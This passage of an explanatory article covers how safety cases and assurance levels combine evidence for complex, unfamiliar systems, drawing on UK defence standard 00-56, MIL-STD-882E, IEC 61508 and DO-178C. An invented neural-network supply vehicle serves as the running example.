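# Assurance levels in safety cases: how independent evidence is combined for complex, unfamiliar systems

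## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to assure a claim?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write one so that somebody else, usually a regulator or a senior official, can decide whether the system should go into service. In Britain, the operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft have to produce them.

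Until the 1970s, most safety law consisted of separate regulations for each industry, which lawmakers wrote after accidents and which told employers exactly what precautions to take. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the regulator of British military flying, traces the move away from this approach to a committee under Lord Robens, whose work led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The Act set goals and left employers to work out how to meet them. It did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries adopted them to show that they had met the goals. In 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people, and the public inquiry led to regulations in 1992 that brought safety cases to the offshore industry. Contractors to the British armed forces now work under the Ministry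 of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which calls for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) defines a claim as a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of what people have observed or tested, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A useful claim about a whole vehicle or aircraft is usually too broad for any single test to settle, so engineers break it into smaller and smaller claims until the smallest rest directly on evidence. The result is a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

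Almost any relevant information can serve as evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) allows factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information. A safety case must also address counter-evidence, which could refute a safety claim, such as an accident in service or a test the system failed. The full body of evidence can be very large, so decision-makers normally read a safety case report, which summarises the argument and the main evidence at one point in time.

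People preparing a safety case can easily gather evidence and neglect the argument that connects it to the claim. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the causes and wrote of "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper". The Military Aviation Authority found the same fault more widely, with too many safety cases storing documents without such an argument.

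To assure a claim is to give people good grounds for believing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, speak of justifiable confidence in the truth of a claim about a critical property such as safety. Assurance is distinct from safety itself. If a team tests a vehicle for another month and finds nothing to fix, the vehicle is as dangerous as it was before, but the team has better grounds for its claims about the vehicle.

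### An invented example: the supply vehicle

The following example and its figures are invented. An army wants an uncrewed vehicle to carry stores along unpaved tracks between a depot and forward positions. Cameras and a laser scanner feed a neural network, which engineers have trained on labelled images to recognise people. When the network detects a person in the vehicle's path, a controller applies the brakes.

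An "encounter" is any occasion when a person is in the path and the vehicle still has room to stop. The claim is that the vehicle fails to stop on at most one encounter in 10,000. Four kinds of evidence bear on it:

- **Track trials.** A trials team staged 4,602 encounters with moving dummies at a proving ground. The vehicle stopped every time.
- **Simulation.** The developer ran one million encounters in software. The simulated vehicle failed to stop in 40 of them, or one in 25,000.
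- **Design analysis.** Engineers traced how a fault in a sensor, the network or the brakes could leave the vehicle moving, and they reviewed the images on which the network had trained.
- **Supervised field record.** The vehicle worked for six months with a soldier following behind, who could stop it by radio. It had 900 encounters and hit nobody. The soldier pressed the button twice, and nobody can say whether the vehicle would have stopped by itself.

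### Hazard, risk and ALARP

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A moving vehicle is a hazard to a person standing in front of it. The risk depends on the vehicle's weight and speed, how often people step in front of it, and how often it fails to stop. If people step in front of a fleet's supply vehicles 20,000 times a year, and the vehicles fail to stop one time in 10,000, they will fail to stop about twice a year.

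The arithmetic does not determine whether two failures a year would be acceptable. The Ministry of Defence defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a system can count as safe and still hurt someone. A risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) once the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whoever creates the risk must take a precaution unless they can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate.

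That weighing requires a numerical estimate of the risk. For the supply vehicle, the uncertain part of that estimate is how often the vehicle fails to stop, and how well we can know this depends on the kind of failure.

### Random and systematic failure

Some failures come from wear or breakage, such as when a brake actuator seizes or vibration cracks a camera mount. Engineers call these random failures and can estimate fairly well how often they happen. For example, they run several hundred actuators until they seize and record how many hours each one lasted. Because the actuators wear out more or less independently, the results are a decent guide to the next batch.

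A systematic failure comes from a fault in the specification, design, data or software. Suppose the supply vehicle's training images included nobody crouching under camouflage netting, and the network classifies such a person as a bush. Every vehicle in the fleet has this fault from its first day, but it has no effect until a vehicle encounters someone under a net in the wrong light. The vehicle then drives on, and it would do so whenever the same circumstances recurred.

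Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, recall that some software experts used to think probability did not apply to software failures. They reasoned that a program that always fails in the same circumstances, and never in others, has no "reliability" to measure. Bloomfield and colleagues say that by 2007 it was widely accepted that probability does apply, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will make the program fail or when those inputs will occur in service.

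So a rate of systematic failure is meaningful but hard to measure. A thousand vehicles with the same software all have the same fault, so testing more of them in familiar conditions adds almost no information. The rate also depends on where the vehicles are used. If the army moves them from a unit that never uses netting to one that always does, they will fail more often even though nobody has changed them. And when engineers find the fault and retrain the network, the old test results apply only partly to the new network.

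With ordinary software, an engineer can usually point to the lines of code that meet a given safety requirement. The Ministry of Defence accepts that this may be impossible for a system built with machine learning, and requires some other argument instead.

### How safe, how strict and how sure

The usual measure for a function like emergency stopping is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails on any one occasion when it is needed. For the supply vehicle, each encounter is a demand, and the claim is that this probability is no higher than 0.0001.

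Confidence is also a probability, but it is the probability an assessor gives to the claim being true. Doubt is the remainder, so an assessor with 90% confidence has 10% doubt. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, separate the two probabilities by where the uncertainty lies. Even someone who knew the vehicle's exact failure probability could not predict which encounter would go wrong, because that uncertainty is in the world. Assessors do not know the exact failure probability either, and this second uncertainty, which belongs to the assessment, is the one that more evidence can reduce.

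People who discuss the vehicle's safety may therefore mean its true failure probability, which nobody knows; the target chosen for it; or the confidence that the evidence gives in the target being met. None of the three determines the others. A vehicle with a true failure probability of one in 50,000 encounters is five times better than its target, but the army may still have too little evidence to believe that it meets the target. A vehicle that fails once in 5,000 encounters is twice as bad as its target, yet it has about a 40% chance of completing 4,602 trials without a failure.

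Strictness and confidence pull against each other, and a short calculation shows how hard. Bishop and colleagues take a system that has met 4,602 demands without failing. An assessor can then be 99% confident that its probability of failure on demand is below one in 1,000. Suppose the assessor began by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* demands without a failure, the doubt about whether the probability is below *p* is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *n* + 1. With *p* at 0.001 and *n* at 4,602, that comes to 0.01. The supply vehicle's track trials had the same number of encounters, so the formula gives these results for a range of targets:

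| Claim: the vehicle fails to stop on at most | Confidence from the track trials alone |
|---|---|
| 1 encounter in 100 | over 99.99% |
| 1 encounter in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 encounter in 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 encounter in 100,000 | 4.5% |

The vehicle and the evidence are the same in every row. An assessor with good reasons to expect few failures would start from a different belief and get higher figures, but the figures would still fall as the target became stricter.

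The same is true of expert judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues model an assessor who thinks that a safety function most likely fails on 3 demands in 1,000 but is quite unsure. They represent the assessor's belief as a lopsided curve with a long tail towards higher failure rates. For the widest spread they consider, the assessor has only about 67% confidence that the function fails less than once in 100 demands, but 99.9% confidence that it fails less than once in 10. Those two limits are the upper bounds of neighbouring grades in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions, so the same judgement gives weak support for the stricter grade and very strong support for the laxer one.

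The problem came up in practice when Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor had a software-based protection system with a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the safety case for the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system that could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing after licensing supported it with high confidence. But it was never clear how confident the assessors had been in either figure, or how confident they had needed to be. A study group on nuclear computer systems later discussed a companion to ALARP, under which assessors would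 have to be as confident as reasonably practicable (ACARP) in the level of safety they claimed. Nobody had adopted the idea by 2011.

Even the 37% for the supply vehicle holds only if the trials team never missed a failure and the staged encounters matched real ones in kind and frequency. Bloomfield and Rushby would write such assumptions into the argument as claims, each with its own evidence. For the track trials, the claims would include that the scoring was right, that the test procedure was sound and that the software on the track is the software the army will use. The argument also needs a claim that nothing else could have made the trials misleading. Any doubt about these claims lowers the confidence, and usually only experts can judge by how much.

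Dummies on a proving ground may not represent soldiers under netting well, and the other evidence has weaknesses too. The simulation covers far more encounters than any track could, but all its people are computer-generated. Design analysis can show that the vehicle stops if a camera fails, but it can show much less about how the network will respond to an unfamiliar shape. The field record includes real people, weather and mud, but it has only 900 encounters, and in two of them the soldier pressed the button before anyone could see what the vehicle would do.

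## How do UK defence standards scale evidence to risk, complexity and unfamiliarity?

Defence Standard 00-56, now numbered 00-056, contains the Ministry of Defence's safety requirements for its contractors. Part 1 sets out the requirements, which bind a contractor once they are in the contract, and Part 2 gives guidance on meeting them. The Ministry has reissued the standard several times since 1991, and has gone from prescribing how suppliers should work to asking them for enough evidence, without fixing how much is enough.

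### From fixed methods to goals

In the 1990s, engineers used Defence Standard 00-56 to analyse a system's hazards and give each safety function an integrity level, a grade based on the risk the function controls. Software suppliers then followed 00-55, which required them to write the specification for the most critical programs in mathematical notation and prove that the code met it. Suppliers knew from the start what work to do and roughly what it would cost. But a team could follow every prescribed method and still be working from a poor specification, and the methods suited code that people write line by line.

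In December 2004 the Ministry replaced this regime with Issue 3 of 00-56, an interim, goal-based standard. The contractor now had to argue that the system was safe, but could choose the methods. The effort had to match the system's risk and complexity. Issue 4, in June 2007, removed the interim label and added a third factor, "the unfamiliarity of the circumstances involved".

In Issue 4, the Ministry of Defence requires the effort a contractor spends on safety management, the argument in the safety case (clause 9.5) and the "quantity and quality of the evidence" to be "commensurate" with the system's risk, complexity and unfamiliarity. The resulting safety case should be sufficient to show that the system is safe, so far as is reasonably practicable.

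Higher risk raises the confidence that the Ministry needs before it can accept a system. Complexity and unfamiliarity make each trial, review or year of experience less informative, so the contractor needs more evidence to reach the same confidence. This distinction, which Issue 4 does not draw, explains why a system of modest risk can still need a lot of evidence if nobody has built anything like it.

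### Risk before mitigation

Issue 4 scales evidence to "potential risk", meaning the risk the system would pose without any measures to reduce it. The supply vehicle's main such measure is its emergency stop. Without it, the vehicles would drive on at all 20,000 of the fleet's encounters a year. Some people would jump clear, but thousands might not. An emergency stop that meets its target would fail about twice a year across the fleet.

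Scaling the evidence to the risk before mitigation avoids circular reasoning. If the Ministry scaled it to the two failures instead, the vehicle would look fairly harmless, and the contractor could offer a fairly light safety case. But the figure of two holds only if the emergency stop works as well as the contractor claims, which is what the evidence is supposed to establish.

A further clause applies the same reasoning to each measure, so the evidence for a measure must match the amount of risk it removes. Suppose the vehicle also has a flashing beacon, which persuades half the people who would have stepped in front of the vehicle to keep clear. If the beacon turned out to be useless, the risk would double, whereas a useless emergency stop would raise it ten-thousandfold. The contractor can therefore support the beacon with a short trial and put most of the effort into evidence for the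 emergency stop.

The baseline is open to argument, though, because Issue 4 has no rule for deciding what belongs to the bare system. The contractor might limit the vehicle to walking pace and call this part of the basic design, which makes the potential risk look smaller. An assessor might call the speed limit a mitigation and ask what happens if the limiter fails. How the limit is classified changes how much evidence the contractor has to supply.

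### What complexity does to testing and review

Suppose the vehicle has a rubber bumper with a switch behind it that cuts the motor on contact. The switch is either open or closed, so engineers can test both positions in heat, cold and mud. They can also check the whole circuit diagram in an afternoon, and after both checks little about the system could surprise them.

The neural network is harder to test and review. Even if a scene is described by only 20 yes-or-no features, such as rain, dusk, a crouching person or netting, there are more than a million combinations. The 4,602 encounters on the test track could cover less than 0.5% of them, even if no two were alike. Reviewers can't look up the network's rule about netting and check it either, because a trained network is a very large set of numbers and no single number is such a rule.

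Complexity also comes from how parts depend on each other. In Part 2, the Ministry of Defence gives the example of an aircraft that automatically moves fuel around to relieve stress on its wings. If the fuel system fails, the wings bear more stress, so an engineer who examined only the wings or only the fuel system could miss the danger.

Simplifying the design may cost less than gathering more evidence. Part 2 advises designers to place the highest safety demands on simple elements where they can, and to avoid relying on complex ones. A mechanical governor that holds the supply vehicle to walking pace would be easy to test and would give people more time to get out of the way. Safety would then depend less on the network, although the network would be no easier to understand.

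### What unfamiliarity does to experience

Engineers use past experience to decide which failures to look for and to estimate how often they happen. An army that has run trucks for decades has defect reports on their brakes, and an analyst assessing a new truck can use them to draw up a good list of the ways brakes fail. Nobody has such a list for a neural network that steers a vehicle around soldiers on unpaved tracks. The analyst may therefore miss a hazard, and will then underestimate the potential risk.

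The 2007 wording refers to unfamiliar "circumstances", which covers old equipment in a new place as well as new technology. Suppose the army moves the supply vehicles north, and 5% of their encounters now take place in snow. If the vehicle misses half the people it meets in snow, it will fail on 2.5% of all encounters, which is 250 times the target rate. The field record is still accurate, but it can't reveal this problem because none of its 900 encounters took place in snow.

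A crewed truck on the same tracks would be less complex and far more familiar, so under Issue 4 the supply vehicle needs a stronger case than the truck does. The contractor could strengthen the case by staging encounters in snow, at dusk and under nets, and by having people from outside the project look for hazards that the developers have missed. Repeating the track trials with the same dummies in the same light would add evidence but would not provide the stronger case, because it would leave the same combinations and conditions untested.

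### Diverse evidence

Issue 4 also required diverse evidence, so that errors or uncertainties in individual pieces would not compromise the whole argument. The contractor had to agree a strategy for this with the Duty Holder, the person in the Ministry of Defence responsible for managing the system's safety. The 2023 issue keeps the requirement for diverse evidence almost word for word but drops the separate agreement on strategy. The contractor must still agree the overall safety management plan with the Ministry.

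Neither issue defines "diverse". On any ordinary reading, the supply vehicle's track trials and simulation qualify, since one uses real hardware and the other uses software. But if the same engineers drew up a single list of scenarios for both and forgot about camouflage netting, both would miss the same fault. The contractor would have met the requirement for diverse evidence without getting the protection it is meant to provide. To get that protection, someone has to check what the pieces of evidence have in common.

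### The text of October 2023

The Ministry published Issue 8 of Part 1 and Issue 6 of Part 2 together in October 2023. On evidence, Part 1 has three short clauses in a row (10.2.9 to 10.2.11):

- The contractor must provide objective evidence "where practicable". In 2007 the phrase was "where possible", which left slightly less room for excuses.
- The contractor must provide diverse evidence, for the reason given in 2007.
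- The contractor must demonstrate that the arguments and evidence are "sound, comprehensive and trustworthy".

The text does not define these words either. For the track trials, objective evidence might mean logged braking times rather than an observer's opinion. Trustworthiness would depend partly on whether the team calibrated its instruments and recorded every run.

The contractor must also carry out engineering work that is "capable of detecting counter-evidence" (clause 9.10.2). This is demanding if the Ministry enforces it. A trials team that stages only upright dummies in daylight could run thousands of encounters, all with favourable results, and still not meet the clause, because those trials could not reveal the fault with netting. The contractor must name, in the safety management plan, the most effective methods for showing either that a requirement is met or that it is not. Part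 2 adds that the safety case report should include evidence that people have challenged the justification and searched for counter-evidence.

The closest duty in Part 1 of the 2007 issue concerned data from a system already in use. If the data might refute the safety case, the contractor had to find out whether it did. The 2023 text keeps a review of data from service and extends the search to development, when a fault is cheaper to correct and has not yet hurt anybody. On the supply vehicle, both duties would apply to the two times in the field record when the soldier pressed the button. The contractor could replay the sensor recordings to check whether the network had detected the person.

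The definition of "safe" also changed. Under the 2007 definition, a system was safe only if someone had demonstrated that its risks were low enough, so a vehicle with no evidence could not count as safe, however well it worked. The 2023 definition refers only to harm and does not require anyone to demonstrate safety.

### What happened to the three factors

The 2007 wording did not survive. Part 1 of the 2023 issue has no general rule that evidence must match risk, complexity and unfamiliarity, and the word "unfamiliarity" is gone. Other clauses now do parts of the same work:

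| Factor in 2007 | Nearest equivalents in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Potential risk, before mitigation | Requirements for a safety function must match the associated hazard. Confidence in software should match its contribution to system risk. |
| Complexity | The Ministry considers it when deciding the range and depth of safety work. It also affects how often the contractor updates the safety management plan. |
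| Unfamiliarity | The contractor must consider failure modes that nobody has seen before when a system includes new or novel technology. |

The entry on software comes from six principles in Part 2 for "programmable elements", which are software and programmable hardware. Principle 5 makes the confidence established in a programmable element's safety requirements "commensurate to the contribution of the PE to system risk". The supply vehicle relies mainly on its network to protect people, so the contractor would need high confidence in the network and much less in the software that shows the fuel level. The principle resembles the 2007 rule, but it covers only risk and doesn't specify that this means risk before mitigation. A contractor could try to argue that the network contributes little to the risk because it works so well, and the Ministry would have to reject the circular reasoning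 that the 2007 wording blocked.

Of the three factors, unfamiliarity lost the most influence over how much evidence is required. The new clause on novel technology (9.1.7) is in the part of the standard on identifying hazards. A contractor can comply by listing unfamiliar ways the network might fail, and the clause does not require the contractor to gather more evidence as a result. The clause also covers only technology, so it would not apply if the army took a familiar vehicle into snow for the first time.

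Notes elsewhere in Part 1 fill some of the gap. According to one, a normal function can become hazardous in a new environment. Another suggests closer monitoring and more frequent analysis of rapidly advancing technologies. Contractors may need to borrow standards from other industries, or seek outside advice where few people have training in a new technology. This advice is sensible, but notes only support the mandatory clauses. The strongest protection is probably the general requirement that a safety case be compelling for a given application in a given environment. An assessor who finds the environment unfamiliar can argue that the case is not yet compelling, but without the explicit backing of the 2007 wording.

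Part 1 no longer had a rule that combined complexity, familiarity and risk, but the Ministry of Defence evidently still thought in those terms. The three appear together once more in a technical annex, where the Ministry advises that some simplified ways of choosing integrity levels under IEC 61508 are unlikely to be suitable except for "simple, well-understood, low-risk systems".

### Who decides how much is enough

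Evidence must be commensurate with risk, but neither the 2007 nor the 2023 issue specifies how many trials a risky system needs, or how to weigh high complexity together with slight unfamiliarity. Part 1 of the 2023 issue imposes no integrity scheme of its own, because the Ministry prefers contractors to use civil standards such as IEC 61508 where they can. The contractor and the Ministry have to negotiate whatever the standards leave unspecified.

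Under the 2007 process, the Ministry and the contractor accepted the risks once both agreed that the evidence was sufficient. If they could not agree, they were to negotiate with an independent arbitrator, and neither side could unreasonably block an agreement. The 2023 process puts more weight on the start of the contract. The Ministry tailors the standard to the project before inviting bids. Each bidder then responds to each clause and usually submits a draft safety management plan. The chosen contractor may negotiate further tailoring, but only the Ministry can authorise it. The two sides must agree the plan before any safety work begins.

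Contractors can negotiate many of the requirements. Part 2 marks every clause as mandatory, tailorable or partially tailorable, and the clauses on novel technology and on objective, diverse and trustworthy evidence are all tailorable. The clause on detecting counter-evidence is partially tailorable because the Ministry may hire someone else to do that work. A contractor who wants to drop a clause has to show that neither the system's safety nor the evidence for it will suffer, so the Ministry has good grounds to refuse. But the supplier of an unfamiliar system could in principle ask to be excused from the clauses that matter most for it.

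This flexibility is useful because the standard covers purchases as different as pumps, digital maps, warships and maintenance contracts. For an off-the-shelf winch, the Ministry of Defence accepts that a summary of hazards, failure modes and load limits may be enough, with a full safety case only for the lifeboat system that includes the winch. Any fixed evidence requirement would be wasteful for the winch or dangerously low for the lifeboat. Flexibility also helps when the forces need equipment urgently, or when technology changes faster than committees can revise standards. For example, the proofs that 00-55 required in the 1990s need a precise specification, and nobody can precisely specify what every person looks like to a camera.

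Contractors and project managers, however, complain about project risk, meaning the risk of delay and extra cost. Suppose the supply vehicle's developer bids a fixed price that includes 4,602 track encounters, and the Ministry accepts the plan because the developer promises evidence "commensurate with the risk". Two years later an assessor points out that the trials alone give only 37% confidence in the target. Reaching 99% by the same method would take about 46,000 encounters without a failure, ten times as many as the developer priced. Both sides can say that they have followed the standard. The army must now pay more, wait longer or accept a weaker case, and it will be tempted to accept the weaker case because the vehicle is already built.

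Spending more money late in a project cannot always supply missing evidence. The developer can still run extra trials, but independent reviewers can no longer watch the engineers select the training images. An assessor who wants that evidence has to ask for it before the selection begins.

The Ministry recognises the danger, and says in the 2007 issue that managing safety risks and project risks together is essential. Under the 2023 guidance, it may ask bidders for an outline safety argument with the types of evidence they intend to use. It may also ask for a register of uncertainties about safety requirements that could affect cost or timing. Because both requests are optional, a project team in a hurry can leave them out.

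In 2012, Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, proposed a framework for software suppliers and their customers to agree early on the evidence. For the supply vehicle, the developer and the Ministry would go through the claims one by one before the contract starts. For each claim, they would agree what evidence the developer will produce, what doubt it will leave and whether the Ministry can accept that doubt. The disagreement over 4,602 or 46,000 encounters would then come up while the developer could still change the price, the design or the target.

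Early agreement on evidence is hardest to reach for unfamiliar systems, which need it most. Both sides know from the start which failures matter in a familiar truck and which tests reveal them, but they may learn about netting on the supply vehicle only after a year of trials. A list of evidence fixed at the outset would not include it. The agreement therefore has to specify when either side can reopen it and who pays if they do. The 2023 text offers a basis for this because it requires the contractor to review the safety management plan after significant events, such as the introduction of a new technology, and agree any changes with the Ministry. It leaves payment to the contract.

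## Do fixed assurance levels deliver the confidence they promise?

Many standards replace this negotiation with a table. Engineers grade each safety function, mostly by how much harm its failure could do, and then look up the work that the grade requires. The supplier can price that work before signing a contract, and an assessor can check whether the team has done it. But the table only helps if the required work gives good grounds for believing that the function is safe enough.

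### How the US standard grades software

In May 2012 the US Department of Defense issued *MIL-STD-882E*, its standard for system safety. For most hazards, engineers combine the severity and probability of a possible accident into a level of risk. The Department does not let them rely on this method for software, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine. Instead, they combine severity with how much control the software has over the hardware.

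An accident is "catastrophic" if it could kill somebody, disable them totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. Below that come "critical", "marginal" and "negligible" accidents. Engineers then place the software in one of five control categories and read off a criticality index, on which 1 is the most demanding:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
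|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: the software acts, and no safeguard can intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: the software acts, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant: something else must complete each command, and there are several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software informs operators, who need not act on it to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
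| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the depth and breadth of analysis and checking that should give sufficient confidence in the function. Index 1 requires the team to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 omits code analysis, and index 3 also omits design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing.

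The supply vehicle could kill somebody, so the severity is catastrophic. If its network misses a person, nothing else on the vehicle will apply the brakes, so the software is autonomous and gets index 1. In the field trial, a soldier could stop the vehicle by radio. If the soldier had enough time to prevent an accident, the software was only semi-autonomous, but the index was still 1. To reach index 2, the developer would have to let something else complete the network's commands and add redundant, independent safeguards against each hazard. Independence counts in the table, but engineers have to judge whether the safeguards are independent.

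"Autonomous" here describes authority rather than intelligence. A simple timer that fires an explosive charge, with no chance for anyone to intervene, would be in the same category as a neural network. The category description mentions complex software, but novelty does not affect the grading, so the scheme has no equivalent of the unfamiliarity in the 2007 British standard. It does avoid the circular reasoning that the 2007 wording blocked, because the index excludes probability.

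The tasks are not completely fixed, because a team can leave some out if the resulting risk is formally accepted. If a team leaves out work that index 1 requires, engineers record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk, which also needs the agreement of the users' representative. *System Safety*, design guidance from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), warns that accepting leftover risk under the American standard may conflict with Australian safety law. Australian defence officials have to re-examine any hazard that an American official has accepted this way, and add controls where reasonably practicable.

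The table does not define "in-depth" testing either. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives program offices guidance on the tasks. But a supplier who based its price on the table's wording alone could still disagree with the customer over whether to test 4,602 or 46,000 encounters.

The Department has since amended the standard once, in September 2023. DeLuca and Vega (2024), two Pentagon officials, reported in a briefing that this amendment, Change 1, dealt with reducing harm to civilians. They also reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that officials were considering whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt civil standards. A new edition, 882F, would follow only if the officials recommended a revision and the Pentagon's standardisation council approved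 it. In June 2026, the entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) in GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue of standards still listed Change 1 as the current version.

### Integrity levels and software levels

The American index has no failure rate attached to it. IEC 61508, on which many industries have based their own standards, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of failure rates. The numbering runs the other way, so SIL 4 is the strictest:

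| Level | Failures per demand, for functions that people rarely need | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

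The supply vehicle's target of one failure in 10,000 encounters is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4 when measured per demand. But the per-demand column is for functions that face no more than one demand a year, and the vehicle had 900 encounters in six months. At that pace, a vehicle that only just met its target would fail about once every five and a half years. Even if it drove day and night, that would be one failure in roughly 49,000 hours, which is too often for SIL 1, the lowest level.

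A SIL applies to a whole safety function, including its sensors, software and brakes. Engineers can calculate the contribution of random hardware failures, but they have no comparable calculation for systematic faults. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?* explains that IEC 61508 deliberately does not use probability for systematic faults. Instead, a component has a "systematic capability", which is higher if its developers used more of the recommended techniques. A component needs a capability of at least 3 to serve a SIL 3 function.

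Civil aviation grades software by the worst effect that its failure could have on the aircraft. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, list the failure rates that regulators accept for each severity. DO-178C, the software standard that regulators recognise, has a list of objectives for each level, such as showing that tests cover every requirement. For some of them, somebody other than the author must do the checking:

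| Software level | Worst effect | Acceptable failures per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives with independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |

The acceptable failure rate is 100 times lower at Level A than at Level B, and Level A has two more objectives and twelve more independent checks. It is hard to see why that extra work would make software fail 100 times less often.

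### The argument behind the levels

Anyone who reads a failure rate from a grade relies on an argument like this:

- Higher risk calls for more rigorous work.
- More rigorous work leaves fewer faults.
- Fewer faults bring the failure rate into the range for the grade.

Matching rigour to risk is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it depends on rating the risk correctly. Boeing rated unintended activation of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. In 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor readings, that software repeatedly pushed down the noses of two aircraft, and 346 people died in the crashes.

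The grade also depends on which standard the engineers use. Felix Redmill, a British safety consultant, pointed out in 2000 that standards derive their levels in different ways, so a level in one may not match a level in another. Under the American defence standard, a single death is catastrophic, and autonomous software that could cause one gets the top index. Aircraft regulators generally reserve "catastrophic" for accidents with several deaths, so they would usually class a failure that could kill one passenger as "hazardous", which leads to Level B.

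If a tool finds mistakes early and saves more in corrections than it costs, a team should use it at every assurance level, on a fuel display as well as on an emergency stop. Assurance levels matter for work that costs more than it saves, such as having a second team repeat a check.

### Does more rigour leave fewer faults?

Careful review and testing very likely remove some faults, but it is hard to show that each step up a table of assurance levels makes a real difference.

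In 2001, John McDermid and David Pumfrey of the University of York asked why software safety standards disagreed so much about methods. The Ministry of Defence's rules of the 1990s, for example, relied on mathematical proof, while the aircraft standard relied mainly on reviews and tests. McDermid and Pumfrey argued that little evidence linked the methods that standards list for each level to particular failure rates. Without that evidence, a committee has to choose the methods largely by judgement.

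In one of the few direct comparisons of assurance levels, analysts working for the Ministry of Defence around 2000 used tools to check the C-130J transport aircraft's code for errors without running it. They found potentially dangerous errors in software certified to Level A under DO-178B, the previous edition of the aircraft standard, and no clear difference in quality between Levels A and B. The lack of a clear difference is only limited evidence against levels, because A and B have almost the same objectives. Comparing Levels A and D would be a better test.

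The analysts also found far fewer errors per line in code written in SPARK, a restricted programming language with tools that can prove some properties of a program. The choice of method may therefore matter more than the grade. *What do we know about software reliability?* also uses SPARK as an example, and calls the general idea behind the lists of techniques "sort of right".

Most of this work checks a program against its requirements. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, completing the tasks should raise confidence that the software will perform "as specified". The software on the 737 MAX largely did what its specification required. A rigorous team could also write software that meets its specification for a supply vehicle, even if the requirements never mentioned netting. The separate hazard analysis should catch such omissions, but it is weakest on unfamiliar systems.

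### From fewer faults to a failure rate

Faults differ widely in how often they cause failures. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM studied failures in several of the company's large programs. He estimated that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in thousands of years of running, while a small fraction caused most of the failures customers noticed. Removing a hundred of the rare faults may therefore barely change the failure rate.

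Suppose rigorous work removes nine of the supply vehicle's ten faults but leaves the one that makes it miss everyone under netting. If one encounter in 500 involves somebody under a net, the vehicle fails at 20 times its target rate. A less careful team that happened to include netting in its training images could leave more faults and still build a safer vehicle.

Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, safety researchers at York, see a "large inductive gap" between the quality of a development process and the integrity of the software it produces. Even a dependable average would leave uncertainty about any particular system. If 80% of earlier systems at some grade had met their failure range, an assessor could start with about 80% confidence in a similar new one. The standards contain no such percentages, so an assessor cannot tell how much confidence a grade deserves.

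Those who write the standards know this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage from the aircraft standard that bars engineers from treating software levels as failure rates, as they can with hardware figures. The paper also notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4. Such testing would measure the failure rate more directly, but it is hardest at that level because failures should be so rare.

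Suppliers misuse SILs when they complete the tasks for SIL 3 and then claim a SIL 3 failure rate. Redmill also objected to this, because a SIL is a target and following the recommended process does not prove that the product has met it. Suppliers can reasonably answer that a safety function needs some failure rate for its software, since a calculation that covers only wear and breakage leaves out the failures that matter most. But needing a rate is not evidence for the one they claim.

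### The record of certified aircraft software

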